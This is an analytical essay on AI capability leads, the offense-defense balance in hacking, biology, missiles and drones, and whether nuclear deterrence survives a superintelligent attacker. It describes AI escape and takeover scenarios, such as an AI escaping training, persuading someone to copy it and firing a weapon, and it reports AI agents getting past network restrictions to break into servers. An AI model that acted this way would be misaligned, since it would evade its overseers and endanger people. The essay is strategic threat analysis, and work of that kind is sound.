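Today's gaps are easier to measure. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for about a year. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The top position has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks.

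Seven weeks is much shorter than Kokotajlo's three months. But seven weeks is how long a model leads, and companies may stay ahead for longer because they sometimes replace their own leading model with a better one.

The gaps are wider further down the field. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The average difference was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, the average lag was three months, according to *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026). Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, also according to Epoch AI. By Kokotajlo's rough standard, the best Chinese developers would usually be too far behind to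 catch up.

These gaps don't translate directly into military leads. The scores cover only models that Epoch can test, and a company may have a much better one that it hasn't released. An average score also hides differences between skills. A model a few points behind overall could be the best at finding software flaws, which may matter more in a conflict than all the other skills combined. A rival might also close the gap overnight by stealing the leader's model.

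An AI's scores also don't determine how much its owner can do with it. A developer with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of the same AI, and an army needs weapons as well as plans. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) discusses the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. On this view, a very advanced AI might overwhelm an opponent that had only today's AI, but not one whose AI was slightly behind. To gain a decisive advantage, the leader would need a fast and very large improvement, perhaps one big enough to undermine nuclear deterrence.

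Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that in a rapid intelligence explosion a lead of "mere months could be decisive" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025), because those months might separate roughly human-level AI from AI that is far beyond it. If AI capabilities grow slowly now and much faster later, a seven-month gap between today's models is a poor guide to what seven months would mean once AIs do most of the research.

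### What would settle the question

Judging whether a lead is decisive requires knowing the difference between attack time and defense time as well as the length of the lag. Researchers could begin to measure this difference with existing AIs. They could give one team of AIs a realistic network to break into and another team the same network to secure, record how long each takes, and repeat the test with every new generation of models. The defense time would have to include installing repairs everywhere, which can take much longer than writing them.

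Another useful measure could be how quickly robots and factories can build more of themselves. If their numbers still take years to double when AIs are far better than humans at research, Davidson's case for tolerating a six-month gap becomes stronger, at least for attacks that depend on large-scale construction. Tracking developers' relative abilities as AIs take over more of the research would help show whether a lead of a given length is becoming more valuable.

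Such tests could still mislead, because a superintelligence might find a kind of attack that nobody had thought to test. But a clear trend would be informative. If the difference between attack and defense times fell from a year to a month over several generations, a seven-week lead would be enough to win, unless the rival could still retaliate.

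## Which kinds of attack have the advantage, and whether one is enough

Attack and defense times differ from weapon to weapon, and the balance for each weapon changes as both sides spend more. So if AI makes both attackers and defenders ten times as productive, the balance can still shift.

### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models what happens when an attacker and a defender both invest more. In its models of land invasions and hacking, this growth in investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

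An invader can mass its troops at one point, while a defender that doesn't know where the attack will come has to spread out. Suppose a border has ten crossing points, each with room for one division per side, and the attacker needs more than twice the defender's numbers to break through. If each side has one division, the attacker can send its whole division against a tenth of the defender's and get most of it through. If each side has five, the defender can station half a division at every point, and the attacker can't break through anywhere because it can fit only one division at each.

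Software follows the same pattern. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with the same probability *p*. A flaw helps the attacker only if the defender has missed it, so the attacker can expect 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) usable flaws. The last column adds the chance that it has at least one:

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Flaws known only to the attacker (expected) | Chance of at least one |
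|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | About 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | About 0.1 | 10% |

Better search tools help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and then they help the defender. But if one flaw is enough to bring the system down, the defender isn't safe until it finds nearly all of them. Adding layers of defense helps at that point. If both sides find 99% of the flaws in each layer, and the attacker needs a fresh flaw in every separate layer, its chance of success falls from 63% with one layer to 25% with three.

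A lead in finding flaws matters more once both sides are good at it. If a system has 100 flaws, an attacker that finds 99% of them while the defender finds 90% can expect about ten usable ones, but fewer than one if those rates are swapped.

Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the defender does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which is likely if they search with similar AIs. However, their model assumes a fixed stock of flaws. In practice programmers keep adding new ones, and the defender wins in the long run only if it finds flaws faster than they appear. The defender also has to invest in the search, a condition that *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) stresses. Many companies with old systems may not meet it, though an AI protecting itself presumably would.

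*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models attackers who can also corrupt the defender's AI tools. The more a defender relies on those tools, the more an attacker gains by corrupting them, so an early defensive advantage can shrink as the defender spends more. This could be a serious problem for rival AIs, since each would depend on AI for all of its defenses.

#### Why missiles are different

In missile defense, growth in both sides' arsenals probably never starts to help the defender. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting. If the attacker launches 10 missiles, one gets through on average. If both sides fire 100 times as many, an average of 100 missiles get through. To keep the average at one, the ship would need to fire two interceptors at each missile in a salvo of 100, and three at each missile in a salvo of 1,000.

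A defender with a fixed stock of interceptors is worse off. If it has 100 interceptors and each stops one missile 90% of the time, about 10 of 100 missiles get through. If the attacker launches 200, half of them face no interceptor and about 110 get through.

The ship could escape this problem if it could put up a solid wall of interceptors, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it can, because the interceptors would get in each other's way and hit one another.

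### Hacking

A superintelligent attacker could search for flaws without rest, chain them together and run thousands of copies of itself. A superintelligent defender could search its own code in the same way, and it would have the source code, which the attacker might not have. The defender could also rewrite weak programs from scratch.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published tests of how well AI models could attack a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI built the network without planting any route into it, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had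 spent five months designing, building and securing the network, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, no human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. But AISI described its findings as a lower bound on what the models can do.

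These results measure attack skill, not the offense-defense balance. Zero Energy reports what an attack costs but not what preventing it would have cost. If GPT-6.2 Astra could have found and closed the same holes beforehand for $100, the balance would favor defense even though every attack succeeded, whereas a cost of $100,000 would strongly favor attack.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, and later models have improved faster than that. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, attack performance rose by a similar amount each time computing power was multiplied by the same factor, with no sign of leveling off. So a rich attacker can buy better results, but each further gain costs much more than the last. Neither finding measures how fast defense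 is improving.

#### Giving the same AI both jobs

Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, came closer to measuring the balance by asking the same AI systems to exploit flaws and to repair them. On 209 publicly known memory flaws, the systems succeeded this often:

| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
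| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

The difference in the last row is small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.5 made 40 more successful attacks than GPT-5.3-Codex but only three more successful repairs, so nearly all of its advantage was on offense. Among five software environments with no public fixes for the flaws, repair scored higher in two and attack in three. Repair also scored higher in both of the study's cryptographic environments.

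After defenders had stopped the original attack, another attack still worked in 92 of 524 follow-up tests (18%). The tests weren't independent, so 18% isn't the failure rate of a typical repair, but the results do show that defenders can't rely on the first successful patch.

Attack and repair had different criteria for success, so even this study can't establish which costs less. It also leaves out the time needed to install a repair on every machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review published in February, concluded that it was uncertain whether AI helped attackers or defenders more. It noted that one AI system in a US government competition found 77% of the flaws that the organizers had planted. If each side independently found 77 of 100 flaws, the attacker would find about 18 that the defender missed, down from a peak of 25 when each side finds half. But planted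 flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

The same report said nobody had reported an AI carrying out a complete cyberattack in the real world on its own. That was out of date by July. Heldt and colleagues recount that OpenAI agents in a security test that month used previously unknown flaws to get past their network restrictions and broke into servers at the AI company Hugging Face.

#### Speed and layers

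Defenders don't have to prevent every break-in if they can end each one quickly. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) finds that against the cheapest attacks, the defender does best to spend only on faster response. In one case, this cut the expected time under the attacker's control from 0.79 to 0.30 in the model's time units, and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10. Like detection, faster response helps little if the attacker needs only a moment inside.

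Small differences in speed can have a large effect when an attacker has to get through many layers of defense. Suppose there are ten layers and the attacker has a 50% chance at each. It succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts. If a slightly faster attack raises the chance at each layer to 60%, it succeeds about once in 165. An AI running thousands of copies could make that many attempts in a day. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) reports this kind of sensitivity to small differences, but also points out that defenders can slow an attacker down, for example by limiting data transfers or locking accounts.

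Defenders may also get a head start. In mid-2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, according to AISI. If the developers of closed models give defenders early access, defenders have roughly that long to fix flaws before anyone can download a similarly skilled model. Two rival superintelligences wouldn't get this head start unless one of them was ahead.

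### Pathogens

Biology looks worse for the defender, at least when the defender is human. Garfinkel and Dafoe did not model pathogens, but one of their conditions for growth to favor the defense is that the defender can eventually cover every route of attack. That is harder in biology than in software, because a program has a limited number of flaws while an attacker can keep designing new pathogens. General measures such as Buterin's air filters are the best substitute for covering every route, since they work against many airborne diseases at once.

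In a biological attack, a superintelligence would give the attacker expertise that few people have. It could help the defender just as much with designing vaccines, but someone would still have to make and deliver billions of doses. An outbreak that began with 1,000 cases and doubled every week would reach the whole world in about 23 weeks if nothing slowed it. If making and delivering the vaccine took a year, it would arrive too late even if it were designed in a day.

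A defender with a stronger AI than the attacker's could still lose. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find cures for toxins that a somewhat weaker model designed.

The evidence about today's AIs is again mostly about attack. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology lab procedures. Researchers also used an AI model to design a heavily modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. Early studies of whether AI helps people with harmless tasks that stand in for weapons work found little or no benefit over the internet alone. A more recent study found a substantial benefit.

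None of this establishes that a novice could make a weapon. Equipment, restricted materials and practical skill remain obstacles, and according to the report, defenses such as screening DNA orders, better ventilation and broad antiviral drugs should reduce the danger. The obstacles to making a weapon would matter less for a superintelligence with its own laboratory and robots. The main question would then be whether defenders could stop the disease from spreading.

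### Missiles, drones and molecular machines

A superintelligence could help either side in missile defense. If it raised each interceptor's chance of hitting from 90% to 99%, then with one interceptor per missile, only 10 of 1,000 missiles would get through instead of 100. But it could also design missiles that are harder to hit, or decoys that use up the defender's interceptors. Its biggest effect might be on the number of weapons, since automated factories could build far more of them. Larger salvos on both sides favor the attacker.

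Drones may be different because a defending drone can hover, coordinate with others and shoot down several attackers one after another. With enough drones, the defender might be able to seal off the airspace around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected larger swarms to help attackers at first and thought it plausible, but far from certain, that they would later help defenders. Their model is less relevant if guns or lasers turn out to be the main defense.

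There is less public evidence on swarms than on hacking. The war in Ukraine is an imperfect guide. Prepared defenders there have often been hard to dislodge, but an attacker that only wants to destroy a data center doesn't have to capture ground.

Eric Drexler warned in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that microscopic machines able to copy themselves from whatever material is around them might spread too fast to stop if nobody had prepared. In 2000, Robert Freitas estimated that such machines would need about 20 months to consume life on Earth if they spread slowly enough that their heat didn't quickly reveal them. Faster ones would give off more heat, so vigilant defenders should have some warning. Nobody has built such a machine. A superintelligence might find a design that doesn't fit Freitas's assumptions, but it might also build defensive machines in advance.

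### Whether one weak domain is enough

In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025) argue that even if defense wins in most of these domains, losing in one could be enough to lose everything. They start from the "Swiss cheese" model, in which several imperfect layers of defense cover for each other because their holes rarely line up. Their "single domain theorem" is that the layers fail if attackers can win in any one domain that is sufficient for a takeover.

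This is close to true by definition, because a domain is only "sufficient" if winning it wins the whole contest. The disagreement is over whether such a domain exists. Buterin's reply to Wei Dai, that strong domains can make up for weak ones, works only if an attack must pass through the strong ones.

Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of hacking into a well-protected laboratory, and a pathogen made there would have an 80% chance of defeating the medical response. The AI's overall chance of success is 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. If the AI had its own laboratory, its chance would be 80%.

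In Barten and Martin's example, an AI escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do it again. If each of the four steps had an even chance of working, the plan would succeed about 6% of the time. Defenses against hacking, persuasion and misuse of weapons could each stop the plan.

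But a superintelligence can shorten such chains by acquiring its own laboratories, factories and robots, which leaves it fewer protected systems to pass through. Buterin's argument is therefore strongest while an AI still has to steal or buy what it needs. Strong defenses in some domains can still help by keeping the AI from becoming self-sufficient, or by letting a victim retaliate after an attack.

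Barten and Martin rate biology as strongly favoring attack and cyber as moderately favoring it, but call these ratings speculative and conclude that the overall balance is uncertain. Herd, commenting on their post, thought such defenses could work against AIs of roughly human ability but would gain only months or years against a true superintelligence.

#### When the target is an AI

An AI and a human population are vulnerable to different things:

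| Kind of attack | Against humans | Against a rival AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Can shut down power, water and hospitals | Can delete, corrupt or steal the AI itself |
| Pathogens | Could kill most people | Harm it only through the people it depends on |
| Missiles and drones | Kill people, who are spread over the whole world | Destroy chips and power supplies, if the attacker can find them |
| Self-copying machines | Could destroy the food supply and people's bodies | Could destroy its hardware |

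Attack seems to have its clearest advantage with pathogens, but they matter least in a contest between two AIs that no longer need people. Hacking matters most, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts that defense will eventually gain there. So the single-domain argument gives more reason to fear for humans than to expect one AI to defeat the others.

A contest between AIs could still be dangerous before it reaches that point. If both can find only half of each other's flaws, each would have many ways to break into the other. This stage might last only weeks, but during it each would have a reason to strike before the other finished its repairs. Hacking could also help attacks in other domains, for example by shutting off the sensors that guide a rival's interceptors. But hacking is enough by itself only if it reaches every copy of the rival, including any kept offline.

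### Whether the balance has changed much in the past

Some writers doubt that AI will shift the balance much, because earlier technologies didn't. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers haven't taken over the internet. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. The share of people killed in war each year has varied widely since 1400 but shows little long-run trend. One proposed explanation is that every attacker also has to defend itself, so a technology that helps attack or defense doesn't give any side a lasting advantage.

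The war deaths are weak evidence because they don't measure the balance between offense and defense. Trenches favored the defender in the First World War, and millions died anyway. Death rates may depend more on how many losses countries will accept before giving up. The internet example is also weak, because people put valuable things online only once they can mostly protect them, so losses would look modest whatever the balance was. For example, online shopping became possible because of modern encryption, a large shift toward defense that even governments can't easily break.

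Long-run stability would also not rule out permanent defeats. Many societies in history permanently lost to a neighbor that was only temporarily stronger. The explanation that attackers must also defend themselves applies less well to an AI that uses a weapon to which it is immune.

### What would settle the point

A better test would measure attack and defense together. AISI could run Zero Energy again with a copy of the attacking model defending the network. The defender would get the same budget as the attacker to make repairs before the attack, and AISI would then raise both budgets together. If the attacker's success rate kept rising with the budgets, the contest would still be in the stage that favors offense. If the rate peaked and then fell, the defender would be catching up.

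Researchers could also estimate how close an AI is to finding every flaw in a program by having two copies search it separately. If each finds 40 flaws and they share 16, the program probably has about 40 × 40 / 16 = 100 flaws, and each copy has found 24 that the other missed. If they share 36, the program probably has about 44, and each copy has found only four that the other missed. Similar AIs tend to find the same flaws, so this method would underestimate the total. But if the attacker would use a similar AI, the number that matters is how many flaws only one side has found.

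For biology, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends studying how much AI helps would-be attackers and screening DNA orders to give defenders an advantage. Such studies would be more informative if researchers also measured how long the defense takes, from the first detected case to the last delivered dose.

The single-domain argument needs a different test. Analysts could count the separately defended steps in complete attack plans, then do the same for an AI that owns its factories and laboratories. If every plan against a rival AI still required several such steps, Buterin's view would be right for that contest. Even one reliable plan that required only a single step would be strong evidence for Barten and Martin's view.

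## Whether nuclear retaliation can survive a superintelligent attacker

An AI with a long lead might beat its rival's defenses and still regret attacking if the rival could hit back afterward. Nuclear weapons are the best-studied case, since strategists have spent eight decades working out how a country could retaliate after a surprise attack and how an attacker might prevent it. Nine countries also already have nuclear weapons, so an AI that wanted to dominate everyone would have to deal with those arsenals or with the governments that control them.

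In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could destroy all its rival's weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could cut the networks that carry the order to fire. Or it could shoot down the missiles its rival launches in retaliation. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think nuclear deterrence will probably survive all three, even with advanced AI.

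Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, looked 10 to 20 years ahead and likewise thought it unlikely that any state would gain a lasting advantage over a technologically advanced rival. But Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a disarming strike has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that a large AI lead could make it affordable for a country.

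### How close to perfect a first strike must be

Suppose a country has 100 launchers and that an attack on each one succeeds or fails independently. To have a 95% chance of destroying them all, the attacker must destroy each one with a probability of

0.95^(1/100) ≈ 0.9995, or 99.95%

Anything less reliable quickly becomes a gamble:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 100 | Average number that survive |
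|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 10 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.95% | 95% | 0.05 |

The attacker also has to achieve this on its first try, because it can't rehearse against the real targets.

An attack on each launcher can be less reliable if the attacks all succeed or fail together. If they depend on a sensor network that identifies either all of the defender's decoys or none of them, a 95% chance that the network works is enough for a 95% chance of destroying all 100 launchers. The same applies if a superintelligence finds a flaw shared by every launcher. But if the attack failed, all 100 launchers would survive, so the average number of survivors would be five, compared with 0.05 if the attacks were independent.

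### Finding and destroying the weapons

#### Submarines

Submarines are the hardest targets to find. Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies rely mainly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. AI could help an attacker find them by connecting faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites in ways no human analyst would.

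The size of the ocean limits how much better sensors would help an attacker find submarines. According to Fetter and Sankaran, American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometers and stay within range of Russia. Even if a future sensor could detect a submarine 5 kilometers away, scanning that area once a day would take about 10,000 aircraft drones or 100,000 underwater drones. A daily scan would still not be enough for an attack, because a submarine moving at only 5 knots could be anywhere within about 220 kilometers of its last known position a day later.

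Pimpale thinks satellites could find submarines from their wakes or with lasers, and that underwater drones could then follow them. But Fetter and Sankaran had already concluded in 2024 that a slow submarine 100 meters down makes no detectable waves on the surface. They also argued that a drone would need a nuclear reactor to keep up with a nuclear submarine, and that each submarine could release hundreds or thousands of cheap decoys.

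The estimate of 100,000 drones is a weaker objection when the attacker is a superintelligence. No navy could afford that many today, but an AI with automated factories might. It would still have to send some of them into defended waters, because Russia and China keep their submarines close to home. Rivals would also notice a fleet of that size and have time to respond.

A partial advantage is more plausible than a complete one. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow straits to reach the open ocean, so the US Navy tracked them well at times from the 1960s to the 1980s. Winter-Levy says the Navy never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet deterrent.

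#### Mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks that can hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting. AI is better suited to finding these, because the task is to pick out a few vehicles in an enormous number of images. Satellites that take ordinary photographs can see the ground for only about 30% of the hours in a year, because of darkness and cloud. Radar satellites don't have this limitation, and Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of small ones could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

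But launchers are so rare that even tiny error rates matter. Fetter and Sankaran warn that an algorithm that mistakes other vehicles for launchers only 0.01% of the time could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. This implies about a million other vehicles per launcher, so getting down to one false target for each real one would require an error rate of one in a million. An AI's estimate of its own accuracy may also be wrong. When testers changed the viewing conditions for an experimental US Air Force program, it was right about 25% of the time, but its own estimate was 90%.

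Mobile launchers can be disguised, which makes them harder to find. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile that fitted inside what looked like an ordinary truck. Launchers can also move during the 20 to 40 minutes that an attacker's long-range missiles are in the air. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that an attacker would need up to a dozen warheads to cover the places one launcher could reach along a single road, and at least several dozen if it could use several roads or drive off-road. Destroying 100 launchers could therefore take thousands of warheads. An attacker whose missiles could change course in flight would need far fewer, but the defender might jam or hijack the instructions sent to them.

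A surprise attack in peacetime would avoid much of this. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale points out that Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in known garrisons and most of their submarines in port. The attacker would then have to find only the few submarines at sea. The defender can counter this by keeping more of its forces on the move, but that is expensive and makes accidents more likely.

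#### Silos and warning time

Missile silos don't move and every rival knows where they are, so their missiles survive mainly if leaders launch them before the attacker's warheads arrive. Pimpale argues that missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a response. Cyberattacks or misleading evidence could delay leaders further.

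Missiles that glide through the upper atmosphere would also reduce warning time. In one case Fetter and Sankaran calculated, US leaders would have two minutes to decide after radar confirmed an attack, compared with 14 minutes for an ordinary missile. But satellites would still detect the launch and the hot glider, so the United States could accept confirmation from two separate satellite systems instead of waiting for radar.

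Attacks with more accurate weapons would kill fewer people, because a tenfold improvement in accuracy lets a warhead a thousandth as powerful destroy the same silo. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that an attack on US silos would then kill 10,000 to 40,000 people instead of 1 to 7 million. Pimpale thinks lower death tolls could weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons. However, an attacker would still need powerful warheads to destroy bomber bases and buried command posts. Fetter and Sankaran therefore expect a full disarming strike to kill several million people, which might restrain a government but not a misaligned AI.

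### Cutting command and communications

An attacker could prevent retaliation without destroying any missiles by making it impossible to order their launch. The US system for detecting an attack and ordering a response has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and command posts. Some command bunkers are 700 meters underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit, and AI can do little to make them more vulnerable. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to disable the system, and the hardest to assess.

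Nuclear command systems have flaws. In the 1990s, the US Defense Department found an electronic backdoor that outsiders could have used to send launch orders to its submarines. But an attacker can't test its methods on the real network without risking discovery, and a rival that found the intrusion might think an attack had begun. Goldstein and Salib (2025) add in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the weapons themselves are mostly old technology and not connected to any network.

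Cutting the network may also fail to prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander what to do if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Hacking alone therefore seems more useful for gaining time than for disarming a rival. A delay of a few hours would help an attacker much more against launchers that wait for orders than against a submarine with instructions on board.

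New technology can also strengthen the defender's communications. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a constellation of 30,000 small satellites would keep about two dozen high above the horizon everywhere on Earth. An attacker would have to disable a large share of the constellation to interrupt service for long.

### Intercepting the survivors

Missile defense matters because it lets a first strike succeed while destroying fewer launchers. If an attack had a 95% chance of destroying each launcher and interceptors stopped 99% of whatever the survivors fired, the attacker would do about as well as if it had destroyed 99.95% of the launchers. Pimpale says missile defense is what makes the whole scheme viable.

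Current defenses are far from this. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of success. A system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, according to a figure Winter-Levy cites. Even a defense that stopped 99% of warheads might not be enough against a single submarine, which can carry as many as 200. If it launched them all, two would get through on average, and the chance of stopping every one would be only 13%.

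Pimpale argues that AI could make interceptors cheap. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the attacker can always afford to overwhelm the defense. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender would have the cost advantage. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and he expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware by only about tenfold, which would make an interceptor cost about the same as a missile.

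Even a tenfold cost reduction would be hard to reach by automating office work alone. At two launch companies that Pimpale examined, research and development accounted for 28% to 48% of spending, and administration and sales for another 21% to 22%. If AI made all of that free, costs would fall to between a half and a third of their current level. The rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper parts and production. Pimpale gives some reason to expect this, noting that an instrument that helps a satellite orient itself can cost over $100,000, although its parts cost only a few thousand.

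Space-based interceptors are also limited by coverage, since most are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a 2026 essay, reports that the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably destroy one North Korean missile. At Pimpale's figure of $100,000 each, they would cost more than $160 million. A rival that could add another missile to the same salvo for less would still have the cost advantage.

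But a defense that only has to stop the survivors of a first strike can be much smaller. In his longer piece, Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in space, which would cost $10 billion at his price. If the number needed grows in proportion to the salvo, they could stop about 60 missiles like North Korea's launched together from one area. After a nearly perfect first strike, fewer interceptors would be enough. The obstacle is the time needed to build the system. The Trump administration estimated three years for its Golden Dome missile defense system, which Pimpale considers generous, and rivals could spend those years building more missiles.

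Rivals could also switch to weapons that missile defenses don't stop. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, and a country could smuggle bombs onto its enemy's territory in advance. Glide missiles fly too low for the interceptors that currently protect the whole United States, so Fetter and Sankaran think these missiles would strengthen deterrence.

### How few survivors are enough to deter

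Strategists disagree about whether a first strike must destroy a rival's entire arsenal to be worthwhile. Under the theory of mutual assured destruction, destroying 90% of a major rival's arsenal is pointless, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been US policy, think that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Winter-Levy regards this disagreement as a matter of political judgment that technology can't settle.

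The disagreement matters more if an AI is making the decision. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argued that an AI could accept the destruction of 99% of its own side, as long as its enemy lost everything, because it could rebuild from backup copies. Its ability to rebuild would depend on how hard its data centers and copies are to destroy. An AI that would accept ten surviving launchers needs only a 90% chance of destroying each one, while a government that would accept none needs 99.95%. So an arsenal that reliably deters a president might not deter an AI that had escaped the president's control.

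The essay agrees that an attacker needs a smaller lead if it cares mainly about the distant future and can recover from heavy losses. It also raises the concern that automation might make governments more like such an attacker, since leaders who no longer need their citizens' labor have less reason to protect them.

### Whether AI helps the side that hides

Better AI also helps defenders hide their weapons. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argued in 2023 that AI could improve military deception enough to offset gains in surveillance. Iskander Rehman, a defense analyst writing for the Modern War Institute, gives examples such as underwater drones that imitate the sound and movement of a missile submarine, and false images inserted into a satellite feed. He expects the advantage to swing back and forth between finders and hiders.

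Fetter and Sankaran describe some evidence that a side can deceive an opponent with better technology. Researchers have fooled image-recognition systems with changes too small for people to notice. The same altered image often fools several systems, and its designers don't need to know how any of them work. But researchers have found a defense against each attack, and neither side has a method that always wins. These results also come from systems far less capable than a superintelligence that compares data from many kinds of sensor.

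Geist makes the stronger argument that some tracking problems may be beyond the computing power of any AI, though Winter-Levy wasn't sure he would go that far. The defender doesn't need Geist to be right, because it only has to keep the attacker in doubt. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the defender has fooled the attacker's whole sensor network, the attacker can't be more than 90% sure of success, however accurately it can hit what it sees. Lalwani asked whether a president who was told that an AI had found all of China's nuclear weapons would believe it, and whether that would be enough to launch hundreds of missiles.

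### Matched rivals and unequal rivals

The lag-attack-defense model helps explain why the survival of nuclear retaliation may depend on who is fighting. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to develop the ability to disarm its rival. Suppose the rival needs one year to protect itself with decoys, extra launchers and more submarines at sea. The leader's AI lead must then be longer than the difference between those times, which is one to four years.

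Chinese models have recently trailed American ones by an average of about seven months, so China would probably have time to respond. Russia has no significant AI industry, and Pimpale expects it to rely on open models that are several years behind, which could leave it too far behind to respond in time. The estimate is rough, partly because Pimpale thinks a leader with better AI would also defeat each new countermeasure faster.

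*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It argues that a nuclear arsenal mainly gives a country time, and that a country without advanced AI only postpones its defeat. An attacker that isn't sure of success will hold back, and the defender can use the delay to build a sturdier deterrent, which delays an attack further. The essay predicts that China will keep this up because it has its own AI industry, while Russia will gradually fall behind and smaller nuclear powers will be even easier to disarm or pressure.

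Winter-Levy and Lalwani are more hopeful about the weaker side, because many countermeasures are simple. A country doesn't need advanced AI to cover roads with netting, build dummy trucks or make its launchers drive faster. They also note that the United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times larger than North Korea's but little power to coerce it on matters it cares about.

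North Korea shows that a rival's wealth alone doesn't disarm a small nuclear power. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence that could design new weapons and find every hidden launcher. The essay's own example is the collapse of the Soviet Union under economic pressure, but nobody disarmed the Soviet Union, and Russia kept its nuclear weapons. The case suggests that an arsenal can prevent conquest without preventing political collapse.

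### The danger before a deterrent fails

Goldstein and Salib describe a dilemma for countries racing to build AGI. If nuclear deterrence survives, the winner of the race will not rule the world, because its rivals can still destroy it. If AGI threatens deterrence, countries will take great risks to restore it, whoever is ahead.

The first possibility would still leave the loser much weaker. The United States could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low. Goldstein and Salib expect a country with superior AI to win similar wars elsewhere, while its rivals remain able to protect their own territory. The leading country might also make a series of demands, each too small to justify a nuclear war. If a rival gave up 5% of what it had left each time, it would lose more than half after 14 concessions. But the leader can't be sure which demand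 will provoke nuclear retaliation.

If AGI threatens deterrence, governments might let more officers order a launch, or build systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly stops them. A weak state might even threaten to detonate its whole stockpile at home, hoping the effect on the climate would deter an attacker that could shoot down its missiles.

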